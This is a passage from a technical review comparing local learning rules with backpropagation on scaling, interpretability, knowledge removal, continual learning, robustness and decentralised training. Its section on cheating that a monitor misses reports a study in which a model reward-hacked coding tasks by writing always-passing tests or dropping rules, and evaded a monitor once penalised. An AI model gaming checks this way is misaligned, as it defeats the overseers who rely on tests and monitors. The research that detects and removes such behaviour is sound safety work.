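Yin and colleagues' smaller runs come close to this test, because they include ordinary local learning in which each block has its own readout head. With four blocks and linear heads, perplexity was 22% above backpropagation's at 40 million parameters, 19% at 128 million and 16% at 256 million. The network had 8 layers at the smallest size and 16 at the other two. With two-layer heads, the gap was 12% at 40 million, 15% at 128 million and 9% at 512 million. Neither version shows the steady widening that Wu and colleagues found.

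Splitting a network of fixed size into more blocks, by contrast, widened the gap with backpropagation in both block-wise studies. Moon and colleagues also cite results for a six-layer transformer from *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* (2020), by Michael Laskin and colleagues. The transformer's best loss was 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.65 with two blocks, 3.68 with three and 3.80 with each layer as its own block.

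The number of cuts therefore explains the accuracy loss better than size does, but not completely. Wu and colleagues also trained residual networks of 18 to 108 layers on images, isolating every residual block, which raised the number of blocks from 8 to 53. On CIFAR-100, the gap between backpropagation and the best local method narrowed from 13.1 to 11.1 points, and with stronger data augmentation from 11.3 to 7.8. Each result is a single run. Backpropagation gained less than a point from the extra depth in either setting, so the local methods had little added accuracy to match. Cuts seem to widen the gap most where backpropagation benefits substantially from depth, as it did in the language models.

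Differences in training data also complicate the language comparison. Wu and colleagues had only 50 million tokens of text, so their largest model went through it about 50 times, whereas Moon and colleagues' models and SOLO's largest ones trained on billions of tokens. The cleanest test would isolate every layer and widen the model while keeping the number of layers fixed.

### What matching on data leaves out

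These language comparisons match the number of training tokens but leave out the extra computation that the local heads need.

Training Wu and colleagues' largest model with local cross-entropy used 586.9 million weights, compared with 123.7 million in the model itself. Counting one multiplication per weight, local cross-entropy took roughly four times as much computation per token as backpropagation for this model, and about twice as much for the smallest. If the two methods were compared at equal computation, the gap in their table would therefore widen faster as models grow.

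*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast the loss falls as computation grows, using transformers of 57 to 509 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens with backpropagation or direct feedback alignment. The loss was fitted as proportional to a power of the computation. The exponent was −0.071 for backpropagation and −0.040 for direct feedback alignment, so ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 15% with backpropagation and 9% with direct feedback alignment. Training only the top layer gave an exponent of −0.019, or a cut of about 4%, which shows that direct feedback alignment did train the layers below.

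Direct feedback alignment did not outperform backpropagation at any compute budget, and the gap widened with scale. Filipovich and colleagues favoured it in the comparison by not counting the computation for the backward pass it still needed inside each transformer block. Even when they assumed that it needed only a third of backpropagation's computation, it did not match backpropagation's performance.

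Backpropagation's exponent can be used to roughly correct Moon and colleagues' results for the local method's extra computation, although the exponent comes from different models and data. With four blocks and transformer heads, the local method used 78% more computation at 125 million parameters. Giving backpropagation the same increase would widen the gap from 0.078 to about 0.19 nats. At 400 million parameters, where the heads added 39%, the gap would widen from 0.075 to about 0.13 nats. After this correction the local method looks considerably worse, but its improvement with size looks stronger, because the vocabulary is fixed and the heads add proportionally less computation to a larger model.

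Comparing methods by total computation can also be unfair to local learning, because its blocks can train in parallel. Moon and colleagues report that the local methods in *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* reached an easy loss target on a small transformer with about a quarter of the sequential computation (steps that must run one after another) that backpropagation needed. Only the version with overlapping blocks reached harder targets, with about half the sequential computation. No local version reached as low a loss as backpropagation on the same number of examples.

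## Are locally trained networks easier to interpret?

Researchers who say that local training makes networks more interpretable mean at least four different things by the word:

- People can read the rule that changes the weights.
- People can say what a single unit responds to.
- People can read a prediction from each layer.
- People can follow the computation from input to output.

A network can have any of these properties without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

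### Readable rules

Hebb's rule and Oja's rule each fit on one line, and backpropagation's rule for changing a weight is almost as short. Rules found by computer search are hard to read, because most such searches train a small neural network to produce the weight changes, and that network is itself hard to interpret.

Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, search for equations instead:

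1. For each layer, list the quantities it may use, such as its own inputs, weights and outputs and those of the next layer up.
2. Multiply up to four of these together in every way that gives a single number. In a three-layer network, the first layer has 24 such terms.
3. Give each term a coefficient and add them all up. The sum is the layer's local loss.
4. Train a network from random weights, with each layer following the gradient of its own loss. Then measure the final loss and adjust the coefficients to lower it.
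5. Repeat with new random weights.

The finished rule needs no backward pass through the whole network, but finding it requires backpropagating through all the steps of a training run to adjust the coefficients. For the classification task, the search took about 2.2 million short training runs.

Each input in that tiny task was a single row of 28 pixels from an MNIST digit, with its sign flipped at random so that no linear classifier could solve it, and each hidden layer had 16 units. The researchers found a rule using the digits 0 to 4, then used it to train new networks on the digits 5 to 9. These reached 67% accuracy, against 71% with backpropagation. Training only the top two layers with backpropagation gave 63% with a random first layer and 68% with a first layer fixed at the principal components, which Sanger's 1989 Hebbian rule would have learned.

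The resulting equations are readable. The last layer's loss mostly rewards agreement between the label and the output. The largest terms in the first layer's loss reward strong responses and limit the size of the weights, much as Oja's rule does. One of them, minus the squared length of the layer's weighted sums, is equivalent to Hebb's rule, because gradient descent on it changes each weight in proportion to its input times the unit's weighted sum. A smaller term contains the second layer's activity, which Perin and colleagues suggest partly replaces the backward signal. Without access to the next layer, the rules did worse at classification, as Baldi and Sadowski's theory would predict.

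The published equations include only the largest terms, and Perin and colleagues report no test of whether these shortened rules still train a network. The full rules lost accuracy and stability when the first layer was twice as wide.

Even a learning rule that is easy to understand describes only how the weights change. The function the network learns also depends on the data and the starting weights. Gradient descent can be written in a few short equations and was used to train nearly every large language model, yet nobody can fully explain how any of those models works.

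### Readable features

Competitive Hebbian learning gives the simplest example of a readable feature. Each first-layer neuron's weights end up near the average of the images for which it wins the competition, so on MNIST a picture of these weights can look like a blurred digit. This works only in the first layer, because the weights of later layers apply to activities instead of pixels. In Loverich's supervised Hebbian network, the designer assigns each hidden neuron a class, but knowing the class isn't enough to determine which part of an image the neuron detects.

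Visualizations alone can't show that locally trained networks are easier to interpret than those trained with backpropagation. Perin and colleagues displayed the weights their local rule learned on an image reconstruction task beside those learned with backpropagation and judged the two sets structurally similar. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) uses class activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contributed most to a class score, to argue that Forward-Forward networks learn meaningful features. However, convolutional networks trained with backpropagation also produce such maps.

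Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that each class of image activated its own small group of units in Forward-Forward networks, while most other units stayed silent. They did not find this pattern in networks trained with backpropagation in the usual way, but it did appear when they used backpropagation to train a network on the Forward-Forward objective. The objective therefore seems to produce the sparse activity, whether or not learning is local.

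A likely reason is that squared goodness gives the largest updates to units that are already active. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) gives conditions under which an update makes a layer's activity sparser. In a test with one layer on MNIST, most updates made the activity sparser for more than half the images in a batch, whether the labels were right or wrong.

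Sparse units are not always easy to interpret, but researchers can test whether people or language models can describe them. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a three-layer Forward-Forward module in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single concept. The module took its inputs from CLIP, a network that relates images to text. Each group of neurons trained on images from one broad category, and its layers learned to respond strongly to pairs of images from that category and weakly to mixed pairs.

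For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 images that activated it most. A language model captioned these images and then wrote a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common. Two language models then judged from the captions whether each image fitted the explanation. Their average scores were 0.83 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that every image fitted.

These scores say little about local learning, for several reasons:

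- Tang and colleagues scored 430 neurons, which they had selected because CLIP rated their top images as similar to one another.
- The judges saw only images that activated the neuron strongly. An explanation as vague as "a photo of an object" could have scored 1.
- They report no score for a comparable module trained with backpropagation, and CLIP itself learned its features through backpropagation.

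They also describe a hierarchy in which the first layer responds to objects such as eggnog, the second to things with a shared function, such as chains and padlocks, and the third to backgrounds such as water. Their evidence for this ordering is a set of examples. Networks they trained from scratch with the same method reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.9% for backpropagation.

Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, also claim better interpretability and do compare a measured score with ordinary training. They train the network end to end with backpropagation, adding a Hebbian penalty that pulls each channel's average activity in one convolutional layer toward its average weight. A second stage pulls together the final features of images from the same class. Their score, normalised mutual information, rose by up to 0.15. It measures how well clusters of these features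 match the classes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

That gain doesn't show that any feature became easier to read. The second stage trains directly for tight class clusters, which raise the score. Accuracy also rose by 2 to 10 points, and more accurate classifiers tend to separate classes better. Backpropagation trains every layer, so the experiment can't show an advantage of local learning either.

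None of these studies compared the interpretability of individual features learned by a local rule and by backpropagation in equally accurate networks. Equal accuracy matters, since a less accurate network may have simpler features only because it has learned less.

### Readable layers

Local methods have better evidence for readable layers, because many of them train each layer or block to predict the answer. In O'Shea and Rajendran's Forward Projection, known random matrices produce the label term and the input term in each hidden unit's target, so anyone with the matrices can work backward. If a unit's input term is +1 and its weighted sum is 1.8, subtracting the input term leaves 0.8, which is close to a label term of +1. If sandals have a label term of +1 at that unit, the result counts as a vote for sandals. For a whole layer, the label guess is

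ŷ = tanh(z − sign(aQ)) · U⁺

Here z is the list of weighted sums, a is the layer's input, and Q is the matrix that produced the input terms. U is the matrix that produced the label terms, and U⁺ is the matrix that comes closest to undoing it. The tanh function keeps each vote between −1 and 1. The guess is reliable only if the layer fits its targets well.

On Fashion-MNIST, these guesses became more accurate from the early layers to the later ones. In a network trained to detect heart attacks, O'Shea and Rajendran plotted the guesses along each electrocardiogram. The signal stayed near zero for a healthy patient. It rose where one patient's ST segment (the stretch after the main spike of a heartbeat) was too low, where another's was too high, and where a third had a widened spike followed by an inverted wave. Doctors use these signs to diagnose heart attacks. Networks trained on only 100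 retinal scans per class likewise highlighted fluid, fatty deposits and scarring.

They also measured how well the highlighted regions matched a doctor's markings on 15 electrocardiograms. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.61 for Forward Projection. It was 0.59 for GradCAM, a standard method for highlighting influential regions, on a network trained with backpropagation. The standard deviations were above 0.1, so the two methods are indistinguishable, and both are only a little better than guessing. The network trained with backpropagation was much better at diagnosis.

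Forward Projection has a practical advantage, since people can inspect a layer before the later layers are trained. An expert could notice that an early layer relies on a scanner artefact and stop training at that point.

The largest experiment used SOLO, the block-wise method whose auxiliary heads share the final readout. Yin and colleagues kept the heads of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model after training, so each of its four blocks could predict the next token. On WikiText, the first block had a perplexity of 28.20, about the same as the 28.04 of an entire 340-million-parameter model trained with backpropagation. Deeper blocks usually changed only a few of the predicted words in a passage, most often words that depended on an earlier mention.

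For comparison, they took a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with backpropagation and applied its final readout to its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. The table gives perplexity on 27 prompts.

| Depth | SOLO, four blocks | Backpropagation, read with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 29.4 | 1,347 |
| 14 layers | 28.4 | 290 |
| 20 layers | 29.0 | 45.9 |
| 24 layers (final output) | 27.8 | 19.5 |

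SOLO's intermediate predictions matched the backpropagation model's final top prediction 71 to 75% of the time, compared with 16 to 51% for the backpropagation model's own middle layers.

But the comparison isn't equal, because SOLO's predictions pass through two-layer heads trained for this purpose, while the other model's middle layers were never trained to work with its final readout.

Yin and colleagues separated some of the causes in a 40-million-parameter model by skipping the heads and applying each model's final readout directly to the output of every block. With SOLO, the top prediction matched a backpropagation model's about 60 to 75% of the time from the first block on. When each head had a private readout, agreement stayed at about 10 to 25% until the last block, even though these models also blocked gradients between blocks. Agreement was equally low when all the heads shared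 a frozen readout from a finished backpropagation model. Blocking gradients therefore wasn't enough to make the blocks readable this way, and they also needed a shared readout that had developed alongside local training.

Local training may not be necessary either. Early-exit language models are trained end to end, and they also make predictions from middle layers through a shared readout, so they can stop computing once a middle layer has a good enough answer. A fairer test of SOLO would compare it with such a model of the same size and accuracy.

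Better tools can also make the middle layers of ordinary models more readable after training. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method that uses averaged Jacobians to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts. In their tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate quantities in models' reasoning. The method requires backward passes but no change to training.

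### What a readable guess leaves out

In the previous section's example, the label was 1 when features a and b differed, and a third feature, c, usually matched it. A layer that guesses 1 may have compared a with b or copied c, and the guess alone doesn't show which. If the next layer changes the guess to 0, a reader can see the change but not what caused it. Finding out would mean changing a, b and c separately and tracing which units responded.

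A layer can also be easy to read because it has discarded information, as the early blocks of Wang and colleagues' locally trained networks did. If a layer has kept only a rough guess at the label, there is little to interpret beyond that guess. It is also less useful for checking whether the network relied on something it shouldn't have, because the evidence may already be gone.

Apart from SOLO, most of the evidence comes from small networks on simple tasks. Backpropagation can also produce readable units at that scale, as it did in the family-tree network of 1986, so a readable unit in a small Forward-Forward network is weak evidence that a large one would be easier to understand than a large network trained with backpropagation.

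### Similarity to the brain

Some researchers test whether local learning produces activity more like a brain's. They commonly use representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently a network responds to the two images in each pair, does the same for brain recordings, and correlates the two sets of differences.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a spike-timing rule on the same small convolutional design. The predictive coding and spike-timing versions used backpropagation for their top layers. In brain scans of three people looking at 720 images, an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than any trained one, with a correlation of 0.053 against 0.022 for backpropagation.

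That result has not held up. According to a revision note, the order reverses when the network's units are put on a common scale, and the gap had already disappeared when the networks were given images at the resolution used in training. A single brightness value per image matched V1 as well as the untrained network did. Backpropagation, predictive coding and the spike-timing rule all matched an area that responds to objects better than the untrained network did, but no trained rule differed significantly from another. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 also ranged from 75.0% for backpropagation to 38.8% for feedback alignment.

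In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) got stronger matches from a network that learns to predict what comes next in a video. It has several levels, each with its own loss, and in the main version no gradient passes between levels. They compared how closely this network and two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, matched human brain scans in seven visual areas. The local network matched significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

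Two versions that let gradients pass between levels did about as well, beating the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and losing in 2. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the architecture, the video data or the task of prediction. In three groups of brain areas, though, the local version's downward predictions explained more additional brain activity than those of the version with ordinary backpropagation.

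Even a perfect match with the brain wouldn't make a network easier to understand, because researchers don't fully understand the brain either. The measure also tends to ignore what single units do. Suppose two images produce the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit responds to one image. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is still 1.41, so a comparison based on distances would give the same result. But the second unit now responds equally to both images, and the first responds positively to one and negatively to the other.

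### Following a whole computation

None of the local-learning studies above traces a computation from input to output through a trained network. The clearest demonstration, by OpenAI researchers, used backpropagation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with almost all the weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. With fewer connections, a unit has fewer ways to mix unrelated concepts.

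They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, or circuit, that could still do the task while every other unit was held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training task. The work on local learning lacks this kind of comparison, which uses a measured score and networks of similar ability.

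The circuit for closing a string has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Keeping only this circuit preserved the model's performance, and removing the circuit severely reduced it.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model undercount. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is much stronger evidence that we understand a model than having a readable guess at each layer.

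Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they examined by hand, and they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. Some units kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others didn't. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers don't expect them to match the best models. They have not kept circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

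The sparse transformers became readable because the researchers limited which units could connect. Local learning limits where a weight's learning signal comes from, so a locally trained layer can still connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. Someone could combine the two constraints by training a weight-sparse network in blocks, but the sparse-transformer results give no reason to think that local training would make its circuits easier to follow.

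Full explanations of large models remain out of reach. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team says it has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and toward safety research that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. With natural language autoencoders, for example, Anthropic trains its model Claude to put its own activity into words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from reverse-engineering whole networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

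Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. This is partly why interpretability is urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the translation tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

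## What locality could offer for control over what a network learns

People don't need to understand a whole network to control parts of it. If developers knew which weights held dangerous knowledge, they could delete those weights without being able to interpret them. Local learning looks well suited to this kind of control because each weight learns only from a nearby signal, so people could identify which signal changed it. If no gradient passes between parts of the network, people might also be able to inspect, freeze, retrain or remove one part without disturbing the rest.

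### Separate gradients, shared activities

The claim about history holds up fairly well. When the two-weight network was cut into two blocks, w1 rose by 0.048 because the auxiliary head's prediction was 0.4 too low, and nothing in the upper block affected that change. But each block's input comes from the blocks below it, so the history of a weight in the fourth block still depends on the first three. Even if we know why a weight moved on one example, we still know little about what it does after billions of examples.

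Freezing a part works, but it doesn't require local learning. A program can freeze any layer of an end-to-end network by not updating it.

The argument fails when only one part is retrained. In the earlier example of moving targets, a local update to w1 made a correct output wrong by 0.096, although w2 had not changed. End-to-end training would have left w1 unchanged, because its gradient passes through the frozen upper layer and would have been zero when the output was already correct. Cutting the gradient keeps the upper block's weights from changing, but it also removes the signal that would have kept the block's output correct.

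Removing a part raises a different problem because blocks divide a network by depth, not by subject. In the language models that Moon and colleagues trained, every block learned to predict the next token of the same text, so deleting the third block would not remove what the model had learned about biology. To remove a subject, developers have to train it into known weights, which requires sorting the training examples by subject.

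### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses backpropagation but controls which parts of the network each training example updates. It multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the example. Examples of an unwanted subject update only a reserved region of the network, which the developers delete after training.

Suppose the two-weight network gets a second hidden unit, with an incoming weight of 0 and the same fixed outgoing weight as the first unit, 0.8. The output is still 0.8. On a flagged example, both incoming weights have a gradient of −0.32, but the mask blocks the update to the first unit's weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second unit's incoming weight rises to 0.032 and the output rises to 0.851. Deleting the second unit returns the output to 0.8 and removes everything the network learned from the example.

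If a similar example arrives before the deletion and nobody flags it, the output error is −0.149 instead of −0.2, so the gradient for the first unit's weight is −0.238 instead of −0.32. The reserved unit already reduces the error, so the ordinary weights learn less from the unflagged example. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It gives routing an advantage over data filtering, which drops flagged documents before training, because any document that a filter misses trains the whole network.

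Deleting the region can still damage the rest of the model. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by about 1.7 on a test set related to biological weapons and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. After the researchers retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and 20 steps on two examples from the weapons set, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the weapons set but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The knowledge was partly confined to the deleted units, but the rest of the model had come to depend on them.

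Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by switching off the reserved region for some ordinary training examples. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. After they deleted this region, the model was worse at biology than models that were trained on filtered data and did equally well on other subjects. Training needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

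They then measured how much retraining on a mixture of biology and other text it took to restore the lost knowledge:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

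Absorption was strong in a separate test that aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its remaining knowledge of Spanish matched what an ordinary model would learn from fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

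Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch the modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Training this one model took a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models on filtered data.

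Each version's score was the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on a subject. With half the labels missing, the model with a module removed did as well on the removed subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. When all the data had labels, routing closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both removed subjects more thoroughly in larger models.

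In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues still let examples from the four subjects update the shared weights half the time, because blocking those updates makes the model less competent at a subject when its module is switched on. They measured loss rather than dangerous abilities, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

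### Cheating that a monitor misses

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing behaviour that matters for safety. Its subject is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write code that solved the Countdown number puzzle and a function to test the solution. It got full reward if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed, dropping the rule that each number be used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

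An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way and instead dropped the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

Ward and colleagues then used the monitor to decide which weights to update, without changing the reward. They added two sets of new units to the model and let flagged attempts update only one set. Before they deleted that set, the model cheated on up to 38% of its attempts. Afterward it hardly cheated, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted the same set, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

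They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of coding agents, half of which showed cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating was labeled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while an untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction, most methods rarely cheated and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

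Routing can also fail. If the full model starts cheating every time, training never samples an honest attempt to reinforce. The part that gets deleted may also have learned useful skills. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice.

These experiments all used backpropagation. The error still travelled through the whole network, and the masks restricted only which weights could change. Sorting the examples made the knowledge removable, so developers can have this kind of control without giving up backpropagation. They could use similar masks inside locally trained blocks, but each block would need its own reserved region, and none of these studies tried it. None of the local-learning studies above tested reward hacking, deception or the removal of dangerous knowledge, so their case for safer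 networks is inferred from how the networks are built.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Researchers have more direct evidence on whether local rules let a network learn something new without disturbing what it already knows. Networks trained on one task after another usually forget how to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Split-MNIST, a common test, the network learns two digits at a time and must tell all ten apart at the end.

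*Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026) ran this test on small networks trained with predictive coding. Without protection against forgetting, they ended at chance. Small generators, also trained locally, then produced imitations of the earlier digits to mix in with the new ones. This method, called replay, raised accuracy to 86.8%, or 96% of what the network reached when it learned all the digits together. On CIFAR-10, replay reached only 37.0%. The review concludes that forgetting isn't specific to backpropagation, since any method that lowers a task's loss by adjusting shared weights can overwrite what those weights did before.

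Local rules may still help once replay is in place. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) gave both kinds of network generated replay and measured average accuracy over all the tasks:

| Test | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 68.2% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 52.1% |

This is the best evidence for the benefit that predictive coding's supporters expect, though backpropagation gained slightly more from earlier tasks when learning new ones (8.7% against 6.3%). Predictive coding's two CIFAR-10 results, 37.0% and 78.5%, also show that performance depends heavily on the network and the test. For example, classifying an image is much easier when the network is given the task it belongs to.

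Another local design, in *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026), gave no measurable benefit on Split-MNIST. Its mechanism for regulating how much the weights change made less difference than the random starting point.

### Robustness to altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network fail. Attackers usually find the change by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Networks trained with random feedback often appear to resist such attacks better than networks trained with backpropagation, but this appearance can be misleading.

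In the two-weight network, the loss changes with the input at a rate of −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.08, so an attacker should lower x to increase the loss. If the attacker's program uses a random feedback weight of −0.5 in place of w2, it computes −0.2 × −0.5 × 0.5 = +0.05 and raises x. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 moves the output from 0.8 to 0.84, closer to the target. The attack fails because it changes x in the wrong direction, and the network is no more robust than before.

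Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, tested for this by copying the weights of locally trained networks into a network with an ordinary backward pass and computing the attack there. These attacks were much stronger, and Lin and Sengupta concluded that the apparent robustness was largely an artefact. The local rules also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a non-spiking network reached 74.4% with backpropagation, 71.1% with feedback alignment, 68.3% with direct feedback alignment and 64.6% with a separate loss for each layer.

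This casts doubt on other claims. *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) reports that networks become more robust when fine-tuned with feedback that matches only the signs of the forward weights, and attributes this to the method not relying on precise gradients. The networks could equally have appeared more robust because an imprecise gradient weakened the attack. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that a local rule kept accuracy stable under attacks of size up to 0.1. Both results need to be tested with attacks that use the exact gradient. Lin and Sengupta acknowledge that some local methods could be robust for other reasons, such as the way equilibrium propagation settles toward a stable state.

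### What the whole network is trained to do

Local training can also make a network's overall objective harder to state. In the two-block network, the slope that moves w1 doesn't depend on w2, but the slope that moves w2, (2·w1·w2 − 1)·2·w1, does depend on w1. If both were slopes of a single loss, the first would have to change with w2 at the same rate as the second changes with w1. The first rate is 0, while the second is 8·w1·w2 − 2, or 1.2 at the starting weights. No single loss can therefore produce both updates by gradient descent, so although each block has a clear objective, a developer can't write down one that the whole network is minimising. Training and freezing the blocks in turn avoids this, because each stage then has one ordinary loss.

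Energy-based methods have a single objective, but it may not be the intended one. In a numerical check in *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning*, the predictive coding update with the output clamped had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 to the gradient of the task loss.

A local loss is also only a proxy for how well the finished network performs, so developers who check only local losses can miss a bad network. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, trained blocks to recover the next byte of text from a noisy version of the answer, much as NoProp does with image labels. When the noise was too weak, the blocks could read the answer from their input, and their local losses looked excellent. But the assembled model has to start from pure noise, and its loss was 14.3, far worse than the loss of about 5.5 from guessing evenly among the 256 possible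 bytes. With stronger noise, the assembled model's loss in the same short test fell to 2.8.

Learning inside analog hardware could make networks harder to audit. Auditors can test an exact copy of a digital model, but an analog device differs from its simulation, so a test of the simulation might not predict how the device behaves. If the device keeps learning after the test, the result goes out of date. The hardware demonstrations so far are too small to show how serious these problems would be.

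### Training across scattered machines

Locally trained blocks exchange little data, and Toth and Oprisa, of the company Spheroid Labs, want to use this to make AI training less dependent on large data centres. In their system, each machine trains one block and does not need to hold the whole model. Their best model, which had three blocks of four layers and was trained on a single graphics processor, reached a loss of 1.359 on Wikipedia text, compared with about 1.32 for end-to-end training. A run over the public internet reached 1.811. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the machines' updates arrived in time.

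This matters for regulation because many proposed rules assume that advanced training happens in a few large, visible places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls that assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that large training runs could become harder to detect within a decade.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how distributed training could make AI harder to regulate. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the size that triggers oversight. If volunteers' machines trained a model with no central coordinator, a government might have nobody it could order to stop. But distributed training could also spread control of AI more widely and use private data without collecting it in one place.

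These problems already exist without local learning. The methods that Kryś and colleagues analyse use ordinary backpropagation on several full copies of a model and synchronise the copies only occasionally, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Developers have already trained models with about 10 billion parameters this way across continents. Local learning would also let machines without enough memory for a full copy take part.

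Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most processors to keep their lead, because reducing communication during training doesn't reduce the computation required. They therefore think controls on chip exports will still matter. Local learning doesn't weaken this argument, because its auxiliary heads add computation.
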